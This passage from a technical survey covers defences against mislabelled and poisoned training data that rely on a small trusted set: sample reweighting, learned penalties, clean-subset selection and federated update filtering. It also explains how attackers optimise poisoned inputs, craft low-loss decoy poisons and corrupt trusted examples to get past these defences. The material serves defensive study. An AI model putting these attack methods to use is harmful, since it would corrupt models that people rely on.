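| (1, 2) | 1 | (−0.5, −1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 0, flipped from 1 | (1, 0.5) | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

With these weights and a step size of 1, the parameters move to $(0.7, 0.6)$, and the model gives the flipped point an 88% probability of belonging to class 1, its true class. With equal weights of one third, the flipped label would cancel much of the other two points' contribution, so the parameters would move only to about $(0.17, 0.17)$ and the probability would be 62%.

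In this model the inner product has three factors, $(\tilde p - \tilde y)(p_i - y_i)(\tilde x^\top x_i)$: the model's error on the trusted point, its error on the sample, and the similarity of the two inputs. Ren and colleagues derive a similar expression for deep networks, summed over layers.

The similarity factor can exclude correctly labelled samples and give weight to mislabelled ones. Suppose the batch also contained $(-2, 1)$ with the correct label 1. Its inner product with the validation gradient is −0.25, so the method would exclude it. The point $(1, -2)$, with its label flipped from 1 to 0, would have an inner product of +0.25 and gain weight. Both points lie on the far side of the origin from the only trusted point, so a step that makes label 1 more likely for the trusted point makes it less likely for them. The weight measures whether training on a sample helps with the trusted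 examples, which is a reliable sign of a correct label only if the trusted set contains something similar to that sample.

Ren and colleagues prove that the trusted-set loss never rises from one step to the next if the step size is small enough and each step uses the whole trusted set. The proof also assumes that the training data include the trusted examples, which ensures that at least one training example always has a gradient that agrees with the gradient of the trusted-set loss. The proof covers only the loss on the trusted set, so accuracy on new images has to be measured in experiments.

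### What the trusted images added

Ren and colleagues tested the method with 40% of labels flipped. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The uniform-flip tests used a larger network and 1,000 trusted images, while the background-flip tests used a smaller network and ten trusted images per class. Fine-tuning means training for a little longer on the trusted images alone, and early stopping means stopping the main training before the network memorises the wrong labels.

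| Method | Uniform, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without trusted images* | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| *With trusted images* | | | | |
| Trusted images only | 46.64 | 9.94 | 15.90 | 8.06 |
| Ordinary training, fine-tuning | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
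| Early stopping, fine-tuning | – | – | 85.19 | 55.22 |
| Random weights, fine-tuning | 86.55 | 58.54 | – | – |
| Learned weights | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

With uniform label flips on CIFAR-10, learned weights raised accuracy by 19 points, while random weights, which need no trusted labels, raised it by 18. Fine-tuning the randomly weighted network on the trusted images closed most of the remaining gap, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the learned weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which may be enough as long as the correct label is the most common one.

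Under background flips, the best result without trusted images was 79.24% on CIFAR-10, from a network with an extra layer that models the flips. Ten trusted images per class brought accuracy to 85.19% with nothing more than early stopping and fine-tuning, and to 86.73% with learned weights. So most of the benefit came from having the trusted images, and the choice of method mattered less. On CIFAR-100 the learned weights did more, with a lead of four points over early stopping and fine-tuning. (The paper gives the same CIFAR-100 result and margin of error, 36.56 ± 0.44, for random weights and for another baseline under background flips, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

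Learned weights have a clearer advantage when the trusted set is very small. Ren and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set in a test on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped to one class. Cutting the set to 15 images in total across the ten classes lowered accuracy by only about two points, and adding images beyond 100 did not help. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images and caught up only at around 1,000. The validation gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, which takes fewer images than training a network to recognise the classes. If each trusted example is somebody's medical record, a method that needs 15 or 100 is much easier to justify than one that needs 1,000.

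The trusted set also helps with rare classes, which a loss threshold would tend to discard. In a test on handwritten 4s and 9s, with up to 200 times as many 9s as 4s, using a balanced trusted set of ten images kept the increase in error to about two percentage points. Resampling the rare class and focusing on high-loss examples both did far worse.

Learning sample weights made training take about three times as long. When no labels were wrong, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, as expected of a method that relies on a small sample. Learned weights seem worth using when labels are flipped toward particular classes and checked labels are scarce. When labels were flipped uniformly on an easy dataset, the benefit hardly justified the trusted set.

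Comparing the method with MentorNet is difficult because the published accuracies for MentorNet differ. Ren and colleagues list it at 76.6% on CIFAR-10 with uniform flips, close to the 77% of the MentorNet version without trusted labels. Jiang and colleagues report 89%, but with five times as many trusted images as Ren and colleagues had and slightly fewer wrong labels.

### Meta-Weight-Net and faster variants

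Ren and colleagues compute every weight from scratch in each batch and then discard it. Meta-Weight-Net, which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps what it has learned in a small network with one hidden layer. Like MentorNet, this network turns an example's loss into a weight, but it learns from the trusted-set loss, so nobody has to mark which training labels are wrong. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, describe three steps per batch. If $\phi$ is the small network's parameters and $w_i(\phi)$ the weight it gives example $i$, they are:

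1. Take a trial step on the main network with the current weights, which gives $\hat\theta(\phi) = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i w_i(\phi)\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$.
2. Move $\phi$ in the direction that lowers the trusted-set loss at $\hat\theta(\phi)$.
3. Return to $\theta$ and take the real step with the updated weights.

The inner product of sample gradient and validation gradient appears again in the second step, but it now adjusts a curve, shared by all examples, that maps loss to weight. If training on examples with losses around 3 tends to raise the loss on the trusted set, this step lowers the curve around 3. The curve has far fewer outer variables than a scheme with one weight per example, which should make it harder to overfit a small trusted set. But two examples with the same loss get the same weight, so the method can again fail to distinguish a mislabelled truck from a rare but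 correctly labelled one.

The second step takes a lot of computation because the derivative has to pass through the trial step and every layer of the main network. Xu and colleagues measured it at more than 80% of the total. Training Meta-Weight-Net on a subset of WebVision with about 50,000 images could take four days on four graphics processors.

Xu and colleagues sped up training by computing the inner product over only some layers, which is possible because it is a sum over layers. Their method, FaMUS, learns which layers to include and uses only about four. The time per training step fell from 933 to 284 milliseconds for Meta-Weight-Net, and from 839 to 244 for Ren and colleagues' method. Accuracy also rose slightly. With 40% uniform label flips on CIFAR-10, it went from 89.6% to 90.5% for Meta-Weight-Net and from 86.9% to 87.6% for Ren and colleagues' method. Xu and colleagues think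 the selected layers give a less noisy gradient. Picking four layers at random saved much less time and gave lower accuracy.

These figures are the highest test accuracy that each network reached at any point in training. A defender without a large clean test set wouldn't know to stop training at that point, and a network that later memorised the wrong labels would keep the same figure.

Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the trusted set with training examples that a statistical model had sorted into a "probably clean" group. With 40% uniform flips, this reached 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for Meta-Weight-Net with trusted labels. They credit the substitute set's much larger size, although the networks also differed. The result is another sign that trusted labels aren't needed against uniform flips. But if an attacker consistently relabels one kind of truck, those trucks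 might enter the "probably clean" group with their wrong labels.

Weighting can only change how much an example counts, so it cannot make use of an image whose label is wrong. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2021) kept the trial step but used it to train a network that replaces labels. This correction network takes the main network's features of an image and the image's recorded label, and produces a probability for each class. The main network trains on these probabilities, and the loss on the trusted set shows whether the corrections helped. In one of the paper's examples, Meta-Weight-Net failed to reduce the weight of an image of a dog labelled "automobile", while the correction network gave "dog" the highest probability. Gold Loss Correction applies a single table of flip rates to every image, whereas this network can treat images of the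 same class differently.

### When the weights separate correct labels from flipped ones

These experiments don't show why the weights identify wrong labels, or whether they will continue to. Zhai and colleagues argued in 2022 that a broad class of reweighting schemes may bring no improvement over ordinary training in very large networks. They assumed that every weight settles above zero, so the network can still eventually fit every label.

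Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied what happens if weights can reach zero. They analyse a simplified version of the method, in which each weight starts at one half, changes a little at every step and always stays between 0 and 1. There are two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and the loss is the squared error. Let $r_i = f_\theta(x_i) - y_i$ be the network's error on training example $i$ and $\tilde r_j$ its error on trusted example $j$. The weight update is then approximately

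$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i + \beta\, r_i \sum_{j=1}^{M} K(x_i, \tilde x_j)\, \tilde r_j ,$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. The three factors are the same as in the logistic-regression example: two errors and a similarity.

The proof assumes a very wide, fully connected network whose outputs start at zero and whose learning rate is small. The step size for the sample weights must be inversely proportional to the learning rate, so that their product $\beta$ stays constant. The strongest condition, which is on the data, is that the kernel exceeds some margin $\gamma > 0$ for any two inputs of the same class and is below $-\gamma$ for any two inputs of different classes. This rules out cases like the points $(-2,1)$ and $(1,-2)$ above.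 Under these conditions, training goes through three stages.

**Alignment.** At the start every output is zero, so $r_i = -y_i$ and $\tilde r_j = -\tilde y_j$, and the update becomes $\beta\, y_i \sum_j K(x_i, \tilde x_j)\, \tilde y_j$. Every term of the update is positive for a correctly labelled example and negative for a flipped one. The weights reach 1 for correct examples and 0 for flipped ones by step $1 + 1/(M\beta\gamma)$, which is step 11 with $M = 100$ trusted examples, $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$. A larger trusted set or a wider margin reduces the number of steps.

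**Filtering.** The flipped examples stay at zero weight, and the network trains only on correct labels. Its error on the trusted examples shrinks.

**After filtering.** Once the errors on the trusted examples are close to zero, the sum in the update is too. Small approximation errors that were negligible in the first two stages now determine how the sample weights change. Flipped examples can regain weight, and the network can start to memorise them.

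The stated conditions don't depend on the share of flipped labels, because the update compares each example with the trusted set and not with other training examples. In theory, the method could therefore filter a dataset in which most labels are wrong, where a vote among similar pictures would fail. But the data condition is demanding because it has to hold for every example, including those near the class boundary, whose labels an attacker would choose to flip.

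Zhang, Holtz and colleagues show that the condition can be relaxed somewhat. Same-class similarities need not be positive if they exceed some common value, different-class similarities are below that value, and the errors on the trusted set nearly cancel out. A related result, which covers only the first step, applies when an average is subtracted from the features and the trusted set has equal numbers of examples from each class. Their appendix adds a condition on how the trusted errors shrink. With this condition, the proof guarantees filtering until the network fits all the trusted examples, rather than only until it fits the first.

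In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights followed the three stages, and the weights of examples with flipped labels drifted slowly away from zero at the end. The theory suggests stopping training when the loss on the trusted set levels off, which a defender can observe. Ren and colleagues found early stopping unnecessary for their method, so the late failure may not affect every version equally.

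### Comparing features instead of errors

The signal fades because it is multiplied by the error on the trusted set. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues therefore propose Feature-Based Reweighting (FBR), which drops the error terms and needs no trial step.

1. Take the network's features for each image, the numbers that enter its last layer, and subtract the average features of the trusted images.
2. Compute the inner product of each training image's features with those of every trusted image, and average these similarities by class.
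3. Subtract the second-highest class average from all of the image's similarities, so that only the best-matching class stays positive on average.
4. Multiply the similarities to trusted images with the same recorded label by a positive factor, and the rest by a negative one. The suggested starting values are $1$ and $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes.
5. Add up the results and move the sample weight by a small multiple of the total, keeping it between 0 and 1.

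The paper's printed formula subtracts this total from the weight, which would penalise correct labels. The derivation adds it, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

With the suggested values and equal numbers of trusted images per class, the subtraction in the third step cancels out, and the total is proportional to the image's average similarity to the trusted images that share its recorded label. A truck labelled "automobile" would then gain weight if its features were closer to those of automobiles than to those of the average image, even if they were closer still to those of trucks. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues change the two factors during training, so the subtraction no longer cancels out.

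The FBR experiments used 2,000 trusted images. In the table, "similar class" means that 40% of the labels in the affected classes are changed to a related class. This affects five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and all 100 in CIFAR-100. The FINE method selects training examples without using trusted labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | CIFAR-10, similar class | CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | CIFAR-100, uniform 50% | CIFAR-100, similar class |
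|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.0 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| FINE | 91.0 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | 85.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | 91.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| FBR | 92.3 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 73.2 |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4 and 12 points from its best epoch to its last. On CIFAR-10 it finished below the figures for ordinary training, although those may come from an earlier epoch. The decline fits the predicted late failure, but it could also arise because Meta-Weight-Net weights each example by its loss alone. Once the classifier memorises a wrong label, the loss on that example is low and no longer distinguishes it from correctly labelled examples.

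FBR's lead over FINE again depends on how the labels are flipped. FBR uses 2,000 trusted images and FINE uses none. FBR did no better than FINE when half the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped uniformly, but it beat FINE by 11.5 points on CIFAR-100 when labels were flipped to similar classes.

FBR's gains on naturally occurring errors were modest. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues tested it on versions of CIFAR labelled by human annotators. On the least accurate set of CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best alternative. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, it reached 74.16%, compared with 73.27% for the next-best method tested and 68.94% for ordinary training. The comparison omitted FaMUS, for which Xu and colleagues had reported 74.4% in 2021 without using any of the dataset's trusted labels.

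## 2018 to 2025: attackers who know about the trusted set

The label errors in these experiments came from random draws, human annotators or web searches, and nobody had designed them to defeat the sample weights. An attacker who knows how the defender uses the trusted set can design poisoned examples to get around that defence, or try to get bad examples into the trusted set.

### Learning a penalty under attack

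Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, use the trusted set to choose the strength of a parameter penalty while an attacker optimises the poisoned examples. If $L(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on the untrusted training data, their two penalised losses are

$$L(\theta) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \;\;\text{(L2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(\theta) + e^{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert_1 \;\;\text{(L1)}.$$

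The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared parameters, while the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values and tends to make many parameters exactly zero. Writing the penalty's strength as $e^\lambda$ keeps it positive for every $\lambda$, so the defender can adjust $\lambda$ by gradient steps without constraining it.

Xiao and colleagues had found in 2015 that linear classifiers with these penalties were very vulnerable to poisoning, but they kept the penalty at one strength however much of the data the attacker controlled. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the defender respond. With $V$ again the loss on the trusted set, and $X_p$ the inputs of the poisoned examples, the problem is

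$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{X_p}\; V(\theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \lambda, X_p),$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is one of the penalised losses on the poisoned training data. The defender lowers the trusted-set loss by changing $\lambda$, and the attacker raises the same loss by changing the poisoned inputs. The attacker knows the training data, the model, the defence and the trusted examples, but can't alter the trusted examples. Few real attackers know this much, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge, but they want to measure the worst case.

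They solve the problem approximately with gradient steps for both sides.

1. Copy a random batch of training examples, flip the labels of the copies, and put them in place of the same number of clean examples.
2. Train the model from a fresh start for a set number of steps.
3. Work backwards through those steps to calculate how the final $V$ would change with every pixel of the poisoned images and with $\lambda$.
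4. Move the poisoned images uphill and $\lambda$ downhill, with step size $\alpha$:

$$X_p \leftarrow \Pi\big(X_p + \alpha \nabla_{X_p} V\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \Pi\big(\lambda - \alpha \nabla_{\lambda} V\big).$$

5. Return to step 2, for 120 to 180 rounds in all.

The operator $\Pi$ clips each value to its allowed range so that a poisoned image remains a valid image. The attacker starts by flipping labels, then keeps those labels fixed and changes the pixels, which makes the attack stronger than label flipping alone.

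The procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally best for the attacker or the defender. If the attacker's search misses a stronger attack, the defence looks better than it is. Step 3 also limits the size of the model because it needs the parameters from every training step, which is about 159 million numbers per round for the largest network in the experiments.

### A penalty limits bad examples without finding them

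The earlier toy case shows what the defender gains. The trusted reading is 10, one training reading is 10, and the attacker chooses the other, $a$. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, training gives $\theta = (10 + a)/(2 + \gamma)$. If the attacker chooses 20, the model ends up at 15 without a penalty and at exactly 10 with $\gamma = 1$. If the attacker chooses 30, bringing the model back to the trusted reading takes $\gamma = 2$, so the best penalty grows with the strength of the attack.

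The bad reading keeps its full weight in both cases, and the defender never learns which of the two readings is wrong. Similarly, an image of a truck labelled "automobile" stays in the training data uncorrected, and the defender gets a more restrained model but no list of examples that may be mislabelled.

An attacker who knows that the defender can only shrink $\theta$ would choose $a = 0$, which leaves the model at 5 or lower. In the experiments, however, the poisoned examples made the parameters larger without a penalty, and the learned penalty counteracted this.

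Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention data hyper-cleaning, which gives each training example its own weight, as another use for the same trusted examples, but they don't test it, so their results don't show which use is better. The argument for the penalty is that it's a standard part of training, so the defender needs no special algorithm. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of its own training data, couldn't replace the trusted examples, because every part would contain poisoned examples.

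### What the learned penalty achieved

The experiments used three tasks with two classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

| Task | Training examples | Trusted examples | Test examples | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 25,393 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers or pullover | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 25,393 |
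| CIFAR-10, airplane or frog | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 198,785 |

For each task, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a network with two hidden layers. The attacker poisoned between 0 and 35% of the training examples, in batches of 350. On MNIST, the attacker had to optimise 274,400 pixel values at once for each batch. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

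They compared the learned penalty with fixed ones. With no penalty, the test error rose sharply under attack. For logistic regression, it also rose sharply with a penalty tuned on clean data, which a defender would have if the attack began after the model was set up. A very strong fixed penalty kept the error fairly steady under attack, but made the model too simple to do well without an attack, especially on CIFAR-10. On clean data, the learned penalty did about as well as no penalty, and under heavy poisoning it did about as well as the very strong one.

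The learned strength grew with the share of poisoned examples and then levelled off. L1 and L2 penalties protected the models about equally well. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), a shorter paper on logistic regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advise organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust such settings regularly.

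The penalty mattered more for the networks, whose greater capacity gives an attacker more ways to change the class boundary. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from fish with 512 training images and 171 trusted ones. With a weak fixed penalty, the test error reached 12% when the attacker controlled 16.6% of the training data. With a learned penalty, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once the attacker controlled about 10% of the data.

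They also gave each layer its own penalty. The penalties on later layers grew faster, which suggests that the attack did more damage there, but the difference between layers shrank under very heavy poisoning. Separate penalties gave nearly the same test error as a single one, so the defender would gain little from them.

### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added 3% poisoned examples designed to get past filters for unusual data. Their attacks raised a linear spam filter's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails, and a classifier's error from 12% to 29% on film reviews. They also found that a stronger L2 penalty can help the attacker.

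Koh and colleagues then kept the poisoned emails the same and varied the penalty from a tenth to ten times its original strength. The error generally rose with the penalty when the defender removed examples far from the centre of their class. Their explanation is that a weakly penalised model can fit the few poisoned examples and still get most of the clean ones right, but a heavily penalised model can't fit both, so it fits the clean ones less well.

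The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because Koh and colleagues used much less poison, filtered the data before training, and gave their defender no trusted set. A defender who chose the regularisation penalty by measuring loss on a trusted set would probably have seen the loss rise with the penalty and picked a weaker one. The trusted set is useful here because the right strength depends on the attack, and a defender who assumes that more regularisation is safer may choose badly.

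Both attacks also need control over the inputs. Koh and colleagues tried adding test examples with flipped labels and unchanged inputs, and this did much less damage against the same filters. The results for optimised inputs therefore probably overstate the damage to someone who faces only flipped labels, such as a hospital with reliable scanners and unreliable annotators.

### A larger trusted set can help the attacker

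Ren and colleagues had found that trusted images beyond the first 100 brought no benefit when labels were flipped at random, but additional trusted examples can do harm when there is an attacker. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set for logistic regression while keeping the training and test sets the same.

Without a penalty, a larger trusted set raised test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. The defender doesn't use the trusted set in this case, so only the attacker can benefit from it. With few trusted examples, the attacker's images overfit them, and some of the damage doesn't carry over to the test images. A larger set gives the attacker better information about the data the model will later process.

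When the defender learned the penalty, smaller trusted sets gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but higher test error on CIFAR-10. Learning the penalty was better than using no penalty in every case, particularly under strong attacks.

The attacker in these tests always saw the whole trusted set, so enlarging it helped both the attacker and the defender. The tests don't measure how much a larger set would help if the defender kept it secret, though secrecy would probably favour the defender. This matters when several parties train a model together, because sharing the trusted examples with every participant would give them to any attacker in the group and expose the people whose records are in the set.

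### Bad examples in the trusted set

The attacker in these experiments can see the trusted set but can't change it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think this is realistic when the defender can vouch for a few sources of data. Koh and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that a trusted set may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who could collect a large one could train on it alone. They considered it an open question whether a defender could use a small set to stop attackers without also rejecting good examples that don't resemble it. They also warn that defences relying on trusted data are particularly vulnerable if an attacker compromises that data.

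In the earlier logistic regression example, an attacker could flip the label of the single trusted point, $(1,1)$, from 1 to 0. The validation gradient would change from $(-0.5, -0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and every inner product would change sign. The method would then exclude both correct training samples and give the mislabelled one a weight of 1.

A few errors among many similar trusted points do far less harm. If three out of ten trusted points at $(1,1)$ had flipped labels, the average gradient would be $(-0.2, -0.2)$, which still points the same way, and the sample weights would be unchanged after normalisation. The sign reverses only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

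But the attacker needs that majority only among the trusted examples that resemble the inputs under attack. If only one of the ten trusted truck pictures shows a fire engine, a wrong label on that picture could be enough to make relabelled fire engines look useful, though the share of wrong labels in the whole trusted set would be tiny. Even a clean trusted set can lack such examples. This problem also arises in federated learning when the server draws its trusted examples from a biased source.

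Checking the labels doesn't rule out every bad example either. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the inputs in ways a person wouldn't notice, and the labels still look correct to an expert. A doctor who checked every scan in a trusted set against its diagnosis could still approve a poisoned scan.

### Searching poisoned data for a clean subset

If all the available data come from untrusted sources, the defender has to find the trusted examples among them. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested five defences that rely on clean data and found that performance fell sharply when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Neither automated tools nor human inspection could pick out clean examples reliably enough, and many of the selections were worse than random ones.

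Meta-Sift relies on the idea that poisoning moves examples away from the distribution of clean data, so a model trained only on clean examples should have a high loss on the poisoned ones. It uses bilevel optimization to search for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, and takes the trusted set from the part used for training.

Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets contained no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks and were large enough for existing defences to work. Selecting a clean set is easier than cleaning the whole dataset because the defender can leave out any number of good examples. The method still depends on poisoned examples differing enough from clean ones to cause a high loss, and an attacker who knows the method would try to avoid that.

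### Pseudo-clean validation sets

Other methods build a substitute for the trusted set during training and rebuild it as the model improves. Xu and colleagues' "probably clean" group was one such substitute. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues, 2022) introduces INOLML, which selects a small set with the same number of examples from each class. The method works in four steps.

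1. Train the network briefly, and treat training examples with a low loss as probably clean.
2. Keep those whose recorded label also matches the network's average prediction over recent epochs.
3. In each class, choose the candidates that would give the most weight to other examples of that class. The measure is the similarity of two examples' features times the similarity of their gradients, taken from the last layer. The method favours a varied selection, so that every probably clean example has at least one candidate that supports it.
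4. From these candidates, keep the few whose features are most similar to the rest of their class.

The network then trains with sample weights and corrected labels that depend on the selected set, and the cycle repeats. The table gives test accuracy in percent under uniform label flips. Distill, an earlier method, has nearly the same training procedure but uses hand-checked trusted examples, ten per class on CIFAR-100. FSR also builds its own validation set from examples that the network fits easily after a training step.

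| Method | Trusted labels | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (Ren and colleagues) | yes | 86.9 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 35.1 |
| Distill | yes | 95.9 | 93.7 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| FSR | no | 93.7 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 46.7 |
| INOLML | no | 96.6 | 95.0 | 81.3 | 74.7 |

INOLML beat Distill in three of these four settings without any checked labels. At 80% corruption, between 20% and 45% of its selected examples had wrong labels late in training. These errors do less harm than an attacker's poison, which can ruin a defence at less than 1%, because uniform flips pull the validation gradient in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker's examples all pull it the same way.

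Trusted labels gave better results in some tests where label flips favoured particular classes. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels corrupted this way, a large network reached 94.9% accuracy using Distill with ten trusted images per class, and 94.2% using INOLML. With one image per class and a smaller network, INOLML reached 86.8% and Distill 76.8%. This suggests that when the set is very small, choosing the right images can matter more than checking their labels.

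Hoang and colleagues attribute INOLML's weaker results to confirmation bias. The network selects examples whose labels match its own predictions, then uses them to judge other labels. A mistake the network has learned can therefore enter the validation set, which then helps preserve it. The risk is greatest when candidates are selected only by how much weight they would give to other examples. With this rule, the smaller network's accuracy under the class-specific flips was 56.6%, compared with 89.8% for the full method. Selecting the examples that the network was most confident about also worked worse than choosing at random.

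Rare classes are another difficulty. When Hoang and colleagues combined label flips with strong class imbalance on CIFAR-100, some classes had too few examples to supply ten for the validation set. A hospital with few cases of a rare disease would have the same problem.

### Low loss as a substitute for trust

Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, use a simpler rule to repair a network after training. They treat the 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss as trusted. In each layer, they find the directions in which the layer's inputs vary across these examples, and shrink the weights along directions that carry little of the variation. A direction with a share $s$ of the variation keeps the fraction

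$$\frac{\alpha s}{(\alpha - 1)s + 1}$$

of its weight, where $\alpha$ is a setting to tune. With $\alpha = 100$, a direction with a 10% share keeps about 92%, and one with a 0.1% share keeps about 9%. Like a parameter penalty, this limits the effect of wrong labels without identifying them.

With 25% uniform label flips on CIFAR-10, the repair raised a network's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 correctly labelled examples gave 85.2%, and training from scratch on only the correctly labelled data gave 92.5%. When flips occurred only between cats and dogs and between trucks and automobiles, the repair raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.9%, slightly below the 88.2% from fine-tuning. Kodge and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set with the same kind of label errors as the training data, so the method used no checked labels.

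An attacker can exploit a rule that trusts examples with a low loss. Koh and colleagues first choose "decoy" parameters, which give a high test error but fit the clean training data fairly well. They then search for poisoned examples that lead training towards those parameters and have a low loss under them. One version of this attack took 27 seconds to raise the spam filter's error to 17%, while an attack that followed the gradient of the test loss took 286 minutes. Placing many poisoned examples close together also defeats filters that look for points far from their neighbours.

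These attacks targeted linear classifiers, and deep networks may be harder to fool in the same way. But INOLML and SAP both start from low-loss examples, and INOLML also prefers examples that resemble others with the same label. Both methods were tested on accidental or randomly generated errors, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who knows the selection rule.

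## 2018 to 2026: the trusted set moves to the server

To compute a sample weight, one party must hold both the training example and the trusted set, because the weight depends on the inner product of their gradients. In federated learning, no party holds both. The server can still inspect each client's update unless secure aggregation hides it, as Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Some researchers therefore send the clients a model trained on the trusted set, so that each client can filter its own samples. Others keep the trusted set on the server and judge each client's update as a whole.

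### Letting clients filter their own samples

Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, have the clients do the filtering before federated training starts.

1. The server trains a benchmark model on part of the trusted set and sends it to the clients.
2. Each client computes this model's loss on every one of its own samples.
3. A threshold $\lambda$ separates the samples to keep from those to drop.
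4. Each client takes part in ordinary federated learning with only the samples whose loss is at most $\lambda$.

The threshold comes from comparing two distributions of losses. Let $F_V$ be the cumulative distribution of the benchmark model's losses on trusted examples it did not train on, and $F_P^{\lambda}$ the distribution of its losses on the clients' samples, counting only losses up to $\lambda$. The chosen threshold makes the largest gap between the two as small as possible:

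$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; \sup_{x}\, \big| F_P^{\lambda}(x) - F_V(x) \big| .$$

Suppose the trusted examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the clients' samples have the same four losses plus two higher ones, 3 and 4. With a threshold of $\lambda = 4$, every sample stays, and the largest gap between the two cumulative loss distributions is one third. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the gap is one half, because the rule drops good samples too. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the rule drops only the two high-loss samples, and the gap is zero. Nobody has to guess the share of wrong labels. Finding one threshold for everyone requires the clients' loss values, but not their samples.

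Tuor and colleagues report accuracy up to 25% higher than with training on all the data. Their tests covered irrelevant images as well as wrong labels. The main advantage of filtering individual samples is that a client with a few mislabelled scans loses only those scans. But the filter also drops correctly labelled samples that look unusual to a model trained on a small trusted set. It works only if clients run it, and a client that flips labels on purpose can skip step 4 and train on everything.

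### Judging an update by what it does to the loss

The server can check an update without any help from the client by trying it out. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed this in 2018 with Zeno, a method for distributed training in which some machines may send harmful gradients. In the notation used here, with $V$ the loss on the trusted set, the server gives update $\Delta_k$ the score

$$V(\theta_t) - V(\theta_t + \Delta_k) - \rho \lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2 .$$

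The first two terms measure how far the trusted-set loss falls if the server applies this update alone. The last term penalises large updates. The server then drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

Suppose each of three clients in the earlier logistic regression example holds one training point and takes one gradient step of size 1 from $\theta = (0,0)$. The trusted-set loss starts at 0.693. The steps on the two correctly labelled points lower it by 0.492 and 0.380, while the step on the flipped point raises it by 1.008, so the flipped client ranks last when $\rho$ is small. For a small update $\Delta_k$, the loss falls by about $-\nabla V^\top \Delta_k$. If $\Delta_k$ is a single gradient step, this is the step size times the same inner product that determines sample weights.

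Zeno's server has to choose the penalty $\rho$ and decide beforehand how many updates to drop. If it drops three updates when five clients have flipped labels, it accepts at least two of those clients' updates. If no clients have flipped labels, it still drops updates from three honest clients.

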